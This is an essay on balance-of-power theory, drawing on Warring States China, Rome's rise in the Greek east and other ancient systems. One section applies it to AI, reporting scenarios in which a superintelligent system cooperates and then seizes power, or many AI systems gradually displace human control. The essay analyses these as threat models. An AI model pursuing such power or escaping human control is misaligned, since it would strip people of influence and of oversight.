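# Balance of power and the persistence of rivalry among states, firms and AI systems

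## What balance-of-power theory predicts, and the question it raises about AI

The central claim of balance-of-power theory, which comes from the study of international relations, is that rival states with no authority above them tend to arm or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate, so that none ends up ruling the rest. The theory grew out of modern European history, which it fits fairly well, since no ruler managed to subdue the whole continent for centuries. But in ancient China, Qin had conquered the other kingdoms by 221 BCE, and Rome later conquered the Mediterranean. Some industries likewise keep many competitors for decades, while others shrink to one or two firms.

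The phrase "balance of power" has several meanings. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), which tests the theory on eight ancient and non-European cases, notes that the political scientist Ernst Haas had counted eight by 1953. Most scholars use the phrase to mean a rough equality of strength between two or more states. George W. Bush used it in 2002 to mean almost the opposite, an American pre-eminence that he thought good for freedom. Other research examines whether an even balance brings peace. The theory discussed here does not predict peace, and a system can continue to have several powers through constant war.

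### Waltz's argument

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from two assumptions, which the political scientist John Mearsheimer restates in his article *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). The first is that states are the main actors in world politics and have no higher authority above them, which scholars call anarchy. The second is that each state aims above all to survive, which means guarding its sovereignty.

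Because no higher authority enforces treaties or punishes invaders, each state has to protect itself. Its safety depends on its strength relative to others, so it watches its neighbours and would like to be somewhat stronger than they are. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that when one state becomes dominant, weaker states will worry about its future behaviour even if it acts with restraint today. They can respond by building up their own strength, including by copying the methods that made the leader strong, or by joining forces. Either response offsets the dominant state's power and produces a rough balance, even if no state wants one. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics, where a market price arises among firms that each pursue only their own profit.

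In this theory, balances also recur because a victorious coalition then holds the excess power itself. Waltz's examples were the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, which all collapsed once they had won. He expected any disrupted balance to return one day, but conceded that the theory could not predict when, because it covers the pressures on states but not how governments respond to them. He also conceded that balancing is not inevitable and that a hegemonic power may suppress it, as he thought the United States did in Western Europe.

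Those are large concessions, because a prediction without a date is hard to refute. Around the Mediterranean, a new balance took more than five centuries to form after Rome's rise. Waltz's own examples of resistance to rulers who sought dominance (Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler) all come from modern Europe.

The same premises also support the opposite conclusion. If strength makes a state safer, then so does conquest, and an ambitious state has every reason to keep expanding. Kaufman and colleagues, following the political scientist Victoria Hui, trace both a logic of balancing and a logic of domination to this incentive to expand. Robert Gilpin, a realist like Waltz, agreed that states have this incentive but doubted that balancing would stop them. He argued that expansion benefits a state, at least at first, because better transport and weapons make distant territory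 easier to seize and hold, and in farming societies captured land adds directly to wealth and power. He concluded that one state had unified the system in every civilisation that we know of. The outcome therefore depends on whether resistance grows faster than the conqueror does, which Waltz's assumptions of anarchy and self-interest do not determine.

### Three claims that pass for one

People who invoke the balance of power often run three claims together:

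- Threatened states try to balance.
- Their balancing succeeds in stopping the strongest state.
- Systems of states therefore stay plural over the long run.

Whether states balance, whether they win and whether the system stays plural each require separate evidence. A coalition may form and lose, or win two wars and lose the third. A system may also stay plural without any balancing, because a mountain range stopped the conqueror or his heirs divided the empire. Kaufman and colleagues report that most scholars accept that the outcome in Europe was roughly balanced, but question whether alliances, arming and imitation produced it. In their own cases, the usual outcome was hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others. They also asked whether the losers had tried to balance, since the theory might correctly predict how states behave even if it is wrong about the results.

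Even the claim about conduct is contested. *Reckless States and Realism* concludes that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked so far.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, made a similar distinction in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books. He separated theories of balancing, theories of power balances, and balance-of-power theory proper, and judged that the books gave strong reasons not to treat equilibrium as the natural tendency of international relations. In a post about the article on the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he allowed that a weak version of the theory might be defensible, but only if Waltz's mechanisms were separated from his predictions about whole systems. That version can't be used to predict whether rivalry lasts, because it includes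 only the claim that rivals feel pressure to resist a leader, which could be true even if all but one of them disappeared.

Another way to save the theory is to narrow its scope. *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in *International Security*, keeps the propositions about balancing and the absence of lasting hegemony but denies that they apply universally or that great powers almost always balance against the leading one. This seems the more promising repair. The questions then are in which kinds of system balancing works, and whether a given new case is one of them.

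### The vocabulary, in a world of three states

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have strengths of 5, 3 and 3, and the side with the larger total strength wins any war. This ignores luck, generalship and the advantages of defence, but it is enough to define the terms.

A *pole* is one of the strongest actors in a system, and *polarity* is the number of poles. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the conventional test in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources states can use, and it excels in all of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed force and the competence of its institutions. The test is relative, so no fixed amount of resources makes a state a pole. If the three states have strengths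 of 5, 3 and 3, they are close enough for all three to count as poles, though unequal ones. If A's strength rises to 20 and the others stay at 3, the system is unipolar.

Unipolarity describes how resources are distributed. *Hegemony* is a political relation in which one actor dominates the others, whether or not it has absorbed them. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish the two because a state with overwhelming resources does not always get its way. Kaufman and colleagues treat hegemony as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the system contains states whose foreign policy one state effectively controls. If state A decides whom state B may ally with but leaves B's king on his throne, A exercises hegemony over B. *Consolidation* is the process by which a system of multiple actors comes under the control of one or very few.

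*Balancing* means acting against the strongest actor. B can balance externally by allying with C, which brings 6 against A's 5, or internally by building itself up from 3 to 5. Kaufman and colleagues count only action aimed at the potential hegemon as balancing. If B joins A to settle an old quarrel with C, B is therefore *bandwagoning*, or joining the strongest actor instead of opposing it, even if B calls this balancing against C. A and B then bring 8 against 3, C disappears, and B is left alone with A, which has probably grown.

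*Buck-passing* means leaving the burden of opposition to others. B stays out, and C faces A alone, at 3 against 5. If A wins, the harm to B depends on how much of C's strength A can use. If A can use all of it, A now has 8 against B's 3, and B has little hope of catching up. If holding C's land takes as much strength as the land provides, A stays at 5, but B has lost the only ally that could have helped it outmatch A.

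Neither B nor C can safely pass the buck, because it takes both to hold A. If there is a fourth state, D, also with a strength of 3, any two of the weaker states can hold A, and each would prefer to leave the work to the other two. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Safety from a hegemon benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, so states provide too little of it. Adding D raises the strength that the weaker side could muster from 6 to 9 but makes it less certain that they will muster even 6, so having more rivals is not by itself a safeguard against a hegemon.

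### The AI question

*Slow failure* is a scenario in which humans gradually lose control to many AI systems, as these systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, places it at one end of a range of scenarios. At the other end, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then seizes power. In the versions of slow failure by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, among others, people can lose their influence without any one system being in charge. Such scenarios assume that many AI systems of comparable power coexist for a long time. If one system pulled far ahead early on, it or whoever controlled it could end the competition, and with it the gradual loss of human control.

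Critics answer that one system, or one bloc, would win. Their argument depends on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In the account Amadori and colleagues give, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the best systems improve fastest, so even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its lead to develop weapons, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and stops all other AI programmes by force or threat. Some proponents picture the winner as a coalition of democracies that stays ahead and presses other countries into a non-proliferation regime. They generally assume that people remain in control of the winning AI, but a system outside human control could hold the same kind of lead. Balance-of-power theory suggests an objection,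 since rivals who saw such a lead coming would have strong reasons to copy it, sabotage it or combine against it, though whether they could do so in time is an empirical question.

Many AI systems could coexist for a long time without people keeping their influence. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing Poland until no Polish state remained, each taking a share so that none gained too much on the others. People in a world of many AI systems could be in Poland's position if they were no longer strong enough to count as a major power or useful enough for any side to need as an ally. Conversely, a single dominant system that answered to people would leave at least some of them with a great deal of influence. Evidence about whether rivalry persists therefore bears on one premise of slow failure, that many systems would coexist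 for a long time, but it cannot show how people would fare in such a world.

### Five questions for any set of rivals

Some anarchic systems kept several powers and others fell to one, so anarchy cannot explain the difference. Five questions may help identify what does.

1. **Can a winner use what it takes?** When gains are cumulative, each victory makes the next one easier, as in the case where A goes from 5 to 8. Gilpin thought that farmland worked this way. Strong local loyalties work against it, because a people attached to its own identity rebels more often and costs more to hold.

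2. **Do laggards catch up by copying?** Diffusion is the spread of a leader's technology or methods to others by imitation, trade or theft. Both schools expect it, but they disagree about the timing, as Kaufman and colleagues point out. For Waltz it should help to prevent a hegemon from rising, while for theorists of hegemony it wears one down afterwards. A leader that grows quickly enough can finish in the gap between the two.

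3. **Do threatened rivals combine in time?** A neighbour has good reason to resist, being the likeliest victim and able to fight from its own defences. Distant states have to pay to move their forces, and are tempted to let the neighbour do the work. It may also be unclear who the real threat is until late in the day, and a clever aspirant can buy off potential opponents one by one.

4. **Do barriers or outside powers make the last conquests costly?** Seas, mountains and sheer distance can stop an expansion that no coalition stopped. New entrants can as well. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe stayed plural because powers from its margins, above all Russia and the United States, kept coming in against whichever state was rising at the core.

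5. **Is there an authority above the rivals?** For states Waltz assumed that there was none, although Kaufman and colleagues find that real systems often mix anarchy with some hierarchy. Firms live under courts and competition authorities, which can block a merger or break up a monopoly, and can also grant one by patent or licence. An industry may stay plural for that reason alone, with no balancing by the firms in it. AI developers are firms in this respect, while the governments above them face one another much as Waltz's states do.

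## Warring States China: a balance that lasted three centuries and then failed

For more than three centuries from 656 BC, the states of ancient China checked every state that tried to dominate the rest, as Waltz would expect. Then Qin, a once weak state on the western edge, conquered all its rivals. Waltz cited the period as evidence that freely competing states behave alike everywhere. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, agrees that Chinese and European states behaved alike, but points out that the outcomes were opposite, a difference few scholars of international relations have been willing to confront.

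### The long balance

The Zhou kings had once ruled the region through princes to whom they granted land. After an attack by tribal peoples in 771 BC the royal house lost its military dominance, and the princes went their own way. Hui dates the system of states from 656 BC, when Qi, on the eastern coast, assembled a northern alliance to protect the smaller state of Zheng from Chu, a southern power. It was the first war to involve most of the major states. (Qi and Qin are separate states at opposite ends of the map.)

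One bid for dominance after another then failed. When internal struggles weakened Qi, Jin took over the task of containing Chu and checked it in 632 BC. Neither camp could subdue the other, and in 546 BC they made peace. Wu, Chu's neighbour to the south-east, captured the Chu capital in 506 BC, but Qin came to Chu's rescue, and Wu overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473 BC. In 453 BC three of Jin's ruling clans divided it into Han, Wei and Zhao. Wei became the strongest state of the Warring States period that followed, and attacked first Zhao and then Han. Qi intervened both times and defeated Wei. Qi later made its own bid for dominance, which an alliance of five states crushed in 284 BC.

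The great powers absorbed smaller states while balancing against one another, so consolidation was under way long before the balance failed. According to Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China*, there were hundreds of small states in the early centuries, compared with seven major states and a few medium-sized ones in the Warring States period.

The historical record of this period is patchy. Pines (2016), in *Review of Zhao Dingxin. The Confucian-Legalist State*, explains that the historian Sima Qian, whose chronicle is a main source for the period, had little besides the incomplete records of Qin to work from. A recently published bamboo manuscript describes large wars in the later fifth century BC that he missed. Counts of wars and alliances are therefore less precise than they appear.

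The length of the balance is better established. *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2005), a chapter of Hui's book on the subject, compares it to the whole early modern period in Europe, which she dates from 1495 to 1815. By that measure, the Chinese system had lasted as long by about 336 BC. Balancing had then succeeded for more than three centuries, but Qin's reforms were already twenty years old.

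### The logic of balancing and the logic of domination

In Hui's account, two mechanisms keep a system divided among several states: the balance of power and the rising cost of expansion. She calls them together the *logic of balancing* and takes the second from Gilpin. Armies weaken as they march farther from home, and conquered people are expensive to govern and suppress, so at some point the next conquest costs more than it yields. Realists disagree about which mechanism matters more, but tend to treat both as conditions that rulers can do little to change.

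Hui thinks that rulers can do a great deal to overcome both obstacles, and she calls the means of doing so the *logic of domination*. An ambitious state can use divide-and-conquer diplomacy against the alliances. Because of the collective-action problem, each threatened state may prefer neutrality, a separate peace or a share of the spoils, and the ambitious state can offer whichever works. Ruthless stratagems such as bribery, deception and the slaughter of defeated troops help it win with fewer resources and slow the losers' recovery.

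The most important means, in her view, is *self-strengthening reform*, by which a ruler raises men and money through the state's own administration. The ruler conscripts soldiers instead of hiring them, taxes subjects directly, encourages farming and appoints officials on merit. A state that can do this can supply an army far from home, and can govern and tax the land it takes, so that conquest pays for itself. It also needs fewer allies, who must be given a share of the winnings and might change sides. In the three-state example, such reform determines whether A ends its war with C at 8 or still at 5.

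In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, Hui applies to China the sociologist Charles Tilly's dictum that war made the state and the state made war. Defeat, or the fear of it, pushed each government to reform, and reform let it fight larger wars with better odds of winning.

Hui's framework does not predict who will win. She allows for several outcomes from similar starting points and warns against pushing predictions too far. Because the framework would fit Qin's failure as easily as its success, the case for it rests on the details of Qin's rise.

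### Shang Yang's reforms

Qin was an unlikely conqueror. For centuries it had followed a mostly defensive policy, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost large areas on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 BC its minister Shang Yang began reforms that drew on earlier ones in other states, especially Wei, and went further than any of them.

Qin granted land to every registered man and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. One estimate puts the burden at nearly two-thirds of what a household produced, though historians have no systematic account of Qin's taxes. Military service became universal. Victorious soldiers received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death. Pines describes how Qin also replaced the old aristocratic ranks with ranks of merit, which went mainly to brave fighters and diligent farmers and could not be fully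 inherited. A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages extended the court's reach to individual households.

Diffusion worked against the balance here because Qin, the laggard that caught up, kept growing stronger. Its earlier weakness also helped hide its ambitions, since it could claim with some credibility that it only wanted to regain its old place among the great powers.

By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power from 656 to 357 BC, or 7 per cent. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of 95, or 54 per cent, and won 47 of those 51.

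### How Qin broke the alliances

The weaker states understood balancing perfectly well. From the 330s and 320s BC they had a name for it, *hezong*, a policy of uniting the weak against the strong. Qin's answer was *lianheng*, a policy of drawing states away from such alliances one at a time. Qi Haixia lists eight coalitions against Qin:

| Years BC | Members | Rivals that stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
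| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu (the last two sent no troops) | Qi | Failed |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | Failed |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failed |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Succeeded |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Succeeded |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | Failed |

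The six rivals never all fought Qin together. Hui's tally is slightly less favourable to the allies, with three successes out of eight. On either count, the coalitions won fairly often, but none of their victories did Qin lasting damage.

One reason is that for a long time the states could not tell whom to fear. Qi had replaced Wei as the leading power in 341 BC, and Qin did not match Qi until 288 BC. Meanwhile Qin's six rivals used much of their strength against one another. Of the 95 wars after 356 BC, 27 were among these six. In 284 BC Qin joined Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan in balancing against Qi. Their war nearly destroyed Qi and so removed the rival best able to resist Qin.

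By the time Qin was plainly the greatest danger, it had also beaten Han and Wei, annihilating their best troops in 293 BC. Zhao could still have led a resistance. It had built a formidable cavalry after 307 BC, but used it to conquer a medium-sized neighbour and to expand in the north. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could attack Chu without fearing an attack from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. Zhao fought only when Qin attacked it in 262 BC, and it suffered for this buck-passing within a generation.

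Qin used deception freely. In 341 BC its commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks, seized him, and then took territory with little fighting. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allies and the two strongest states, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre) if it would abandon Qi. Chu did so but received only 6 *li*. Qi did not intervene when Chu's furious king launched two badly planned campaigns against Qin, lost both, and had to give up 600 *li* of his own land.

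Qin also used bribery to weaken its enemies from within. After two years of war it could not defeat Zhao's army, so it bribed high officials to have the able Zhao commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260 BC. By 257 BC Qin held about half of the system's territory, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match its strength. Yet in 247 BC five of them, united under a Wei general, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei removed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui accepts that the outcome may have remained open until then.

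Qin's rivals had copied one another for centuries, and all of them adopted parts of Qin's reforms. But a state that had just lost its army and a third of its land had the fewest resources to rebuild when it most needed to. Qin deliberately made recovery harder by killing large numbers of defeated soldiers as well as taking territory. Pines doubts that the killings depopulated the eastern states, citing a Qin text of the third century BC that describes Wei and Han as still overcrowded after their wars with Qin. If the massacres mattered, it was probably because trained armies were harder to replace than lost population.

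### Making conquest pay

Qin lay far from most of its targets, which should have made conquest harder. It therefore expanded in small steps, taking the nearest land first and turning it into a base that supplied the next campaign and guarded its flanks before moving on.

Hui's 2008 essay in The American Interest describes how Qin controlled the land it conquered. Qin put the land under direct rule, imposed collective punishment and close surveillance, and founded frontier settlements to serve as garrisons. It killed the extended royal families and moved noble and wealthy households to its capital, which deprived any revolt of its natural leaders. By this time the defeated states had fairly orderly administrations of their own, which made them easier to take over whole. Once a district became a Qin county, officials could demand from its households the same land tax, head tax, labour and military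 service that Qin's own peasants owed.

For the invasion of Chu in 226 BC, Qin's king raised 600,000 men from his own population without calling on allies. Qin had held half of the system for thirty years, so many of these men must have come from conquered districts, and Qin was using the gains from earlier conquests to make new ones.

### The last ten years

In 236 BC Qin switched from gradual encroachment to rapid conquest. Its strategist Li Si advised the king that the other states already behaved like Qin's own counties, but that they might recover and form another alliance if he delayed. Qin paid large bribes to prevent any last-minute coalition. Each state fought alone, and some mobilised women and teenagers. Han fell in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

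A system that had lasted more than four centuries disappeared in under ten years, but the balance had been failing for at least half a century. In 231 BC there were still seven states, the same number as a hundred years earlier, but Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single prefecture, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half their land. The strongest state's share of resources was a much better warning than the number of states, which did not change until it was too late to act.

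Qin's own dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, after the rising cost of its campaigns to the north and far south and its heavy demands on its subjects had set off rebellions. The old states returned only briefly before the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire on Qin's administrative foundations. But China was unified less of the time than the usual list of dynasties suggests. The essay in The American Interest, which counts only years when one government monopolised armed force in the Chinese heartland, finds the country unified for 42 per cent of the time between 221 BC and 2000.

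### Why Europe's rulers were weaker

Hui argues that Europe stayed divided among many states for so long partly because its most ambitious states were bad at building their own power. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries through military contractors, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices. She calls these *self-weakening expedients*, which produced soldiers or cash quickly but put part of the state's power into private hands.

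Mercenaries were expensive, hard to discipline and liable to mutiny or change sides when their pay was late, as it often was. Lenders who doubted that a king would repay them demanded control over future taxes, sometimes years in advance. Officials who had bought their posts kept much of the revenue they handled. Governments that relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices were often close to bankruptcy, could seldom win decisively, and could rarely govern or tax the territory they won. Hui calls the rivalry between France and the Habsburgs a "balance of relative weaknesses".

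Europe's balance of power might also have failed. In 1445 Charles VII of France created the first standing army in Europe and sharply raised taxes. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices, and his successors relied on such easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. These methods were hard to abandon later, since the crown would have had to compensate every office-holder and repay every loan. Revolutionary France finally ended them and came close to dominating the continent under Napoleon, but even he drew half of his 600,000 men for the 1812 Russian campaign from allies. France had about 25 million people at the time, probably more than all the Warring States together.

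### Zhao's objections and Hui's reply

In a Chinese-language review of Hui's book, *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the shadow of Western comparative-historical method"), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao (2006) first objects that the comparison is too loose. He argues that ancient China and early modern Europe differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference produced the opposite outcomes, and a clever scholar could invent any number of plausible answers. Hui had anticipated this objection, writing that if scholars compared only cases that matched in all but one respect, they could compare little besides neighbouring countries. She instead looks for the same mechanisms at work in unlike settings. That is a reasonable way to show that self-strengthening can undo a balance, but a weaker way to show that Europe's balance survived because self-strengthening was absent.

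Zhao's second objection is that Hui gives too much weight to rulers' choices. If Louis XIV had read Shang Yang and tried to carry out his programme in France, he would have faced a strong nobility, the church and a wealthy urban middle class, whereas Shang Yang had faced only a declining nobility. European cities had grown rich and partly independent before warfare intensified, so rulers who could not conscript soldiers used the cities' money to hire them.

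In a review of Zhao's later book, Hui replies that she had discussed such starting conditions at length. She had explained the different choices by the timing of trade relative to the formation of the state system. She adds that Zhao's account of how war produced Qin's absolutism and conquest confirms hers, and that he finds differences between them by shifting between broad and narrow definitions of terms such as "bureaucracy". The two are closer on the role of starting conditions than their tone suggests.

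The charge that Hui confuses cause and effect is harder to dismiss. Qi Haixia makes it in those words, and Zhao supplies the examples. Early Chinese states gave newly won land to their nobles, which weakened the rulers and helped to bring down Jin, so they too began with self-weakening methods. Britain fought on borrowed money under a limited monarchy and repeatedly beat France. "Self-strengthening" would explain nothing if it just meant whatever the winners did, but Hui has a criterion that does not depend on who won. She counts British public credit as self-strengthening because the state's own administration drew the money from the general population, whereas the French crown went through financiers. But this concedes much of Zhao's point, because Europe had a second route to power, through commerce and credit, which allowed a rival to match a centralised conqueror without imitating it.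 The Warring States had no such alternative and could compete with Qin only by using its methods.

Zhao also thinks that distance and nationalism mattered more than Hui allows. Hui had answered the argument from geography by pointing to the mountains and great rivers between the Chinese states. Zhao replies that Qin's armies reached open plains once they had passed the mountains to their east, and that Paris is almost three times as far from Moscow as Qin's capital was from Qi's. Hui's later essay in The American Interest attributes Qin's success partly to the small size of the system. On nationalism, Zhao argues that ordinary people in ancient China did not much care who ruled them, while Spanish guerrillas wore down Napoleon's army. Hui replies that European officers, financiers and scholars also served the highest bidder. That is true of elites, but it does not explain the guerrillas.

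Qi Haixia proposes instead that Qin escaped a fatal coalition by restraint. The norms of the period allowed a state to take cities from a great power but not to annex one entirely. Wei and Qi broke this rule and provoked fierce responses, while Qin took land piece by piece until nobody could stop it. Her list of coalitions, which includes three against Wei and Qi, gives this only modest support. Coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where she judges that the target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the six where it had not. Her explanation does fit the timing of Qin's final campaigns and is compatible with Hui's account, in which piecemeal expansion also kept the burden of each step low.

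## Rome and other ancient systems that fell to one power

Qin conquered rivals that never all joined forces against it. Rome's rise over the Greek-speaking eastern Mediterranean began around 200 BC, when several weaker states there sought a strong ally against two expanding neighbours, much as Waltz would have expected. They turned to Rome for help, and within a generation it dominated both them and those neighbours.

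### The appeal of 201 BC

From about 280 BC, Macedon, Ptolemaic Egypt and the Seleucid kingdom, centered on Syria and Mesopotamia, kept one another in check in the Greek east. The historian Arthur Eckstein (2009), in *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic*, traces the end of this balance to Egypt's collapse. A native rebellion had cut the Ptolemies off from much of the countryside and its taxes, the new king was five years old, and Alexandria suffered repeated coups and riots. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, the Seleucid king, agreed to destroy the Ptolemaic regime and seize its resources. Some historians suspect that the kings' opponents exaggerated or invented this pact, but Eckstein thinks the evidence for it, including a new inscription, is decisive.

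In the autumn of 201 BC, envoys from Egypt, Athens, Rhodes, and Pergamum, a kingdom in western Asia Minor, came to Rome to ask for help. All but Pergamum had recently worked against Roman interests. During Rome's earlier war with Philip, the three had tried to arrange a peace between him and Rome's Greek allies that would have left him free to turn on Rome, and a Rhodian envoy had publicly denounced Roman conduct. Eckstein argues that the four governments knew Roman help might end in Roman patronage or even hegemony, but preferred that risk to domination by the two kings, and that Rome was at least far away. Notes on his work on the blog ahorbinski quote him describing Rome as "the least threatening great power" and the result as "empire by invitation".

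The Romans had just finished a seventeen-year war with Hannibal and Carthage. The Boii, a Celtic people, had defeated one of their armies in northern Italy that same year, the popular assembly was reluctant to vote for another war, and conscripts sent east mutinied in 199 BC. In Eckstein's account the Senate acted largely out of fear, which would mean that Rome was balancing too. Hannibal had invaded Italy from distant Spain, and Antiochus, if he gained Egypt, might eventually have had three times Hannibal's resources. Senators also held the widespread belief that the strong should help the wronged, and they owed Pergamum a favour for helping them obtain a sacred stone that, according to a prophecy, would drive Hannibal from Italy.

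Many historians of Rome disagree. W. V. Harris argued in 1979 that Roman society was exceptionally aggressive and went east in pursuit of empire. If so, the envoys merely supplied a pretext. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's 2013 review of Eckstein's *Rome Enters the Greek East* reports that the loudest response to the book has come from Harris's side. Eckstein accepts that the Romans were warlike but replies that their rivals were equally so. The assembly's reluctance supports him on the events of 201 BC, but Rome started this major war a year after finishing another, so it was not merely drawn in reluctantly. For the balance of power, Rome's motive matters less than the willing allies it gained across the Adriatic.

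### How the ally became the hegemon

Roman diplomacy helped keep Philip and Antiochus apart. Zelinskyi (2024), in *The Visit of the Roman Embassy to Egypt in 200 BC*, describes how the Romans, while preparing for war with Philip, tried to persuade Antiochus to stay out of it. Antiochus was busy taking southern Syria from Egypt and left Philip to fight alone. Rome and its Greek allies beat Philip in 197 BC. When Rome fought Antiochus a few years later, Philip helped the Roman army on its march to Asia, and Pergamum and Rhodes also took Rome's side. Antiochus lost most of Asia Minor in the peace of 188 BC. Qin had also used diplomacy to divide its rivals, but Rome needed less deceit because each king had his own reasons to let the other lose.

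Rome annexed nothing in the east at this point. It gave most of Antiochus's lost territory to Pergamum and Rhodes and took its troops home. Yet Eckstein's book *Rome Enters the Greek East* dates Roman unipolarity from about 188 BC. In 168 BC a later Seleucid king, Antiochus IV, was close to conquering Egypt when a Roman envoy ordered him to leave. The envoy drew a circle around him in the sand and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it, and the king withdrew. Rome abolished the Macedonian monarchy that year, and soon afterwards took most of Rhodes's mainland possessions because Rhodes had offered to mediate in its war with Macedon. Egypt kept its own rulers until 30 BC, but for most of that time they could not safely defy Rome.

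It is hard to say whether the Greek states had balanced. Within the Greek east, Philip and Antiochus were the most likely hegemons, so calling in Rome was external balancing. But according to the notes on ahorbinski, Eckstein thinks Macedonian aggression had joined the two halves of the Mediterranean into one system after 217 BC. Rome had just beaten Carthage and was probably the strongest state in that larger system. By the definition that Kaufman and colleagues use, the four states were therefore bandwagoning with the future hegemon, whatever they intended. They could hardly have known this, since ancient states kept no permanent embassies abroad and had few ways to measure each other's strength.

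Their choice was also reasonable given what they did know. A threat weakens with distance, so a state may sensibly side with a strong power far away against a weaker one next door. The Greeks had done this before. Around 225 BC the Achaean League, a federation of cities in southern Greece, called in Macedon against Sparta. Macedon defeated Sparta, and in return for its help the League accepted a Macedonian garrison in Corinth.

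### Soldiers from the defeated

Aggression cannot explain why Rome beat its rivals if they were as warlike as Rome. In *‘A Republic for Expansion’*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007) attributes Rome's success to its constitution, which let it turn defeated peoples into allies and citizens who supplied soldiers for its next wars. Machiavelli had used the title phrase to contrast Rome with republics like Sparta, whose institutions served to preserve them at their existing size.

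Ancient republics were usually small, and their citizens guarded their privileges. When Athens defeated another city, it gained a subject that paid tribute and might defect at the first opportunity. Rome gave some defeated Italian communities citizenship, with or without the vote, and made many others allies, which kept their own governments and owed Rome troops instead of tribute. ACOUP's *The Queen’s Latin or Who Were the Romans, Part II* (2021), an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux, treats this policy as central to Rome's rise. He points out that the Italians did not share a language and religion as the Greek cities largely did, so Rome could not rely on a common culture to hold them together.

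The Greek historian Polybius estimated that in 225 BC Rome and its allies had more than 700,000 men fit for the infantry and 70,000 for the cavalry, over half of them allies. Rome could not have fielded them all, and modern historians dispute the total, but the reserve let it survive defeats that would have finished other states. Eckstein cites census figures in which the number of adult male citizens fell from about 270,000 before the war with Hannibal to 137,000 in 209 BC, then recovered to 219,000 by 201 BC, though he warns against trusting the exact numbers. Hannibal hoped to break up the alliance as well as win battles. Much of southern Italy joined him, but central Italy stayed with Rome.

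Philip V understood this advantage and tried to copy it. In 217 BC he told the Greek city of Larissa, which was short of men, to enrol resident foreigners as citizens. The city did so but then removed many of them from the rolls. Philip wrote back that the Romans gave citizenship even to freed slaves, and that such policies had made them strong enough to found almost seventy colonies. His letters, which survive as an inscription, show that Larissa's citizens did not want to share their privileges. Reforms that strengthen a state often take something from people inside it, and Kaufman and colleagues list those people's resistance among the reasons lagging states fail to catch up.

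Qin and Rome thus both made each conquest add to their strength, but by nearly opposite means. Qin abolished the states it defeated and governed their households directly, while Rome left most Italian communities to govern themselves and took their young men as soldiers for part of the year. The Roman method needed far fewer officials. It also gave Rome a standing reason to fight, because allies owed it soldiers but no money and so were useful only in wartime. The allies' status remained unsettled. Many rebelled in 91 BC after Rome refused them citizenship, and Rome ended the revolt partly by granting it.

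### Eight case studies beyond modern Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, asked whether Rome and China were exceptions. Their article in the European Journal of International Relations reports eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. Waltz had written that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", and the authors wanted evidence from centuries other than Europe's recent ones. Two of the studies, by Eckstein and Deudney, concern Rome, so the eight cover seven systems:

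| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the region until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion |
| India | about 600–232 BC | Magadha absorbed its neighbours and became the core of the Maurya empire |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
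| Mediterranean | from the 3rd century BC | Rome dominated the other states and later annexed them |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain then conquered both |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China was pre-eminent, while Korea, Vietnam and Japan mostly kept their own governments |

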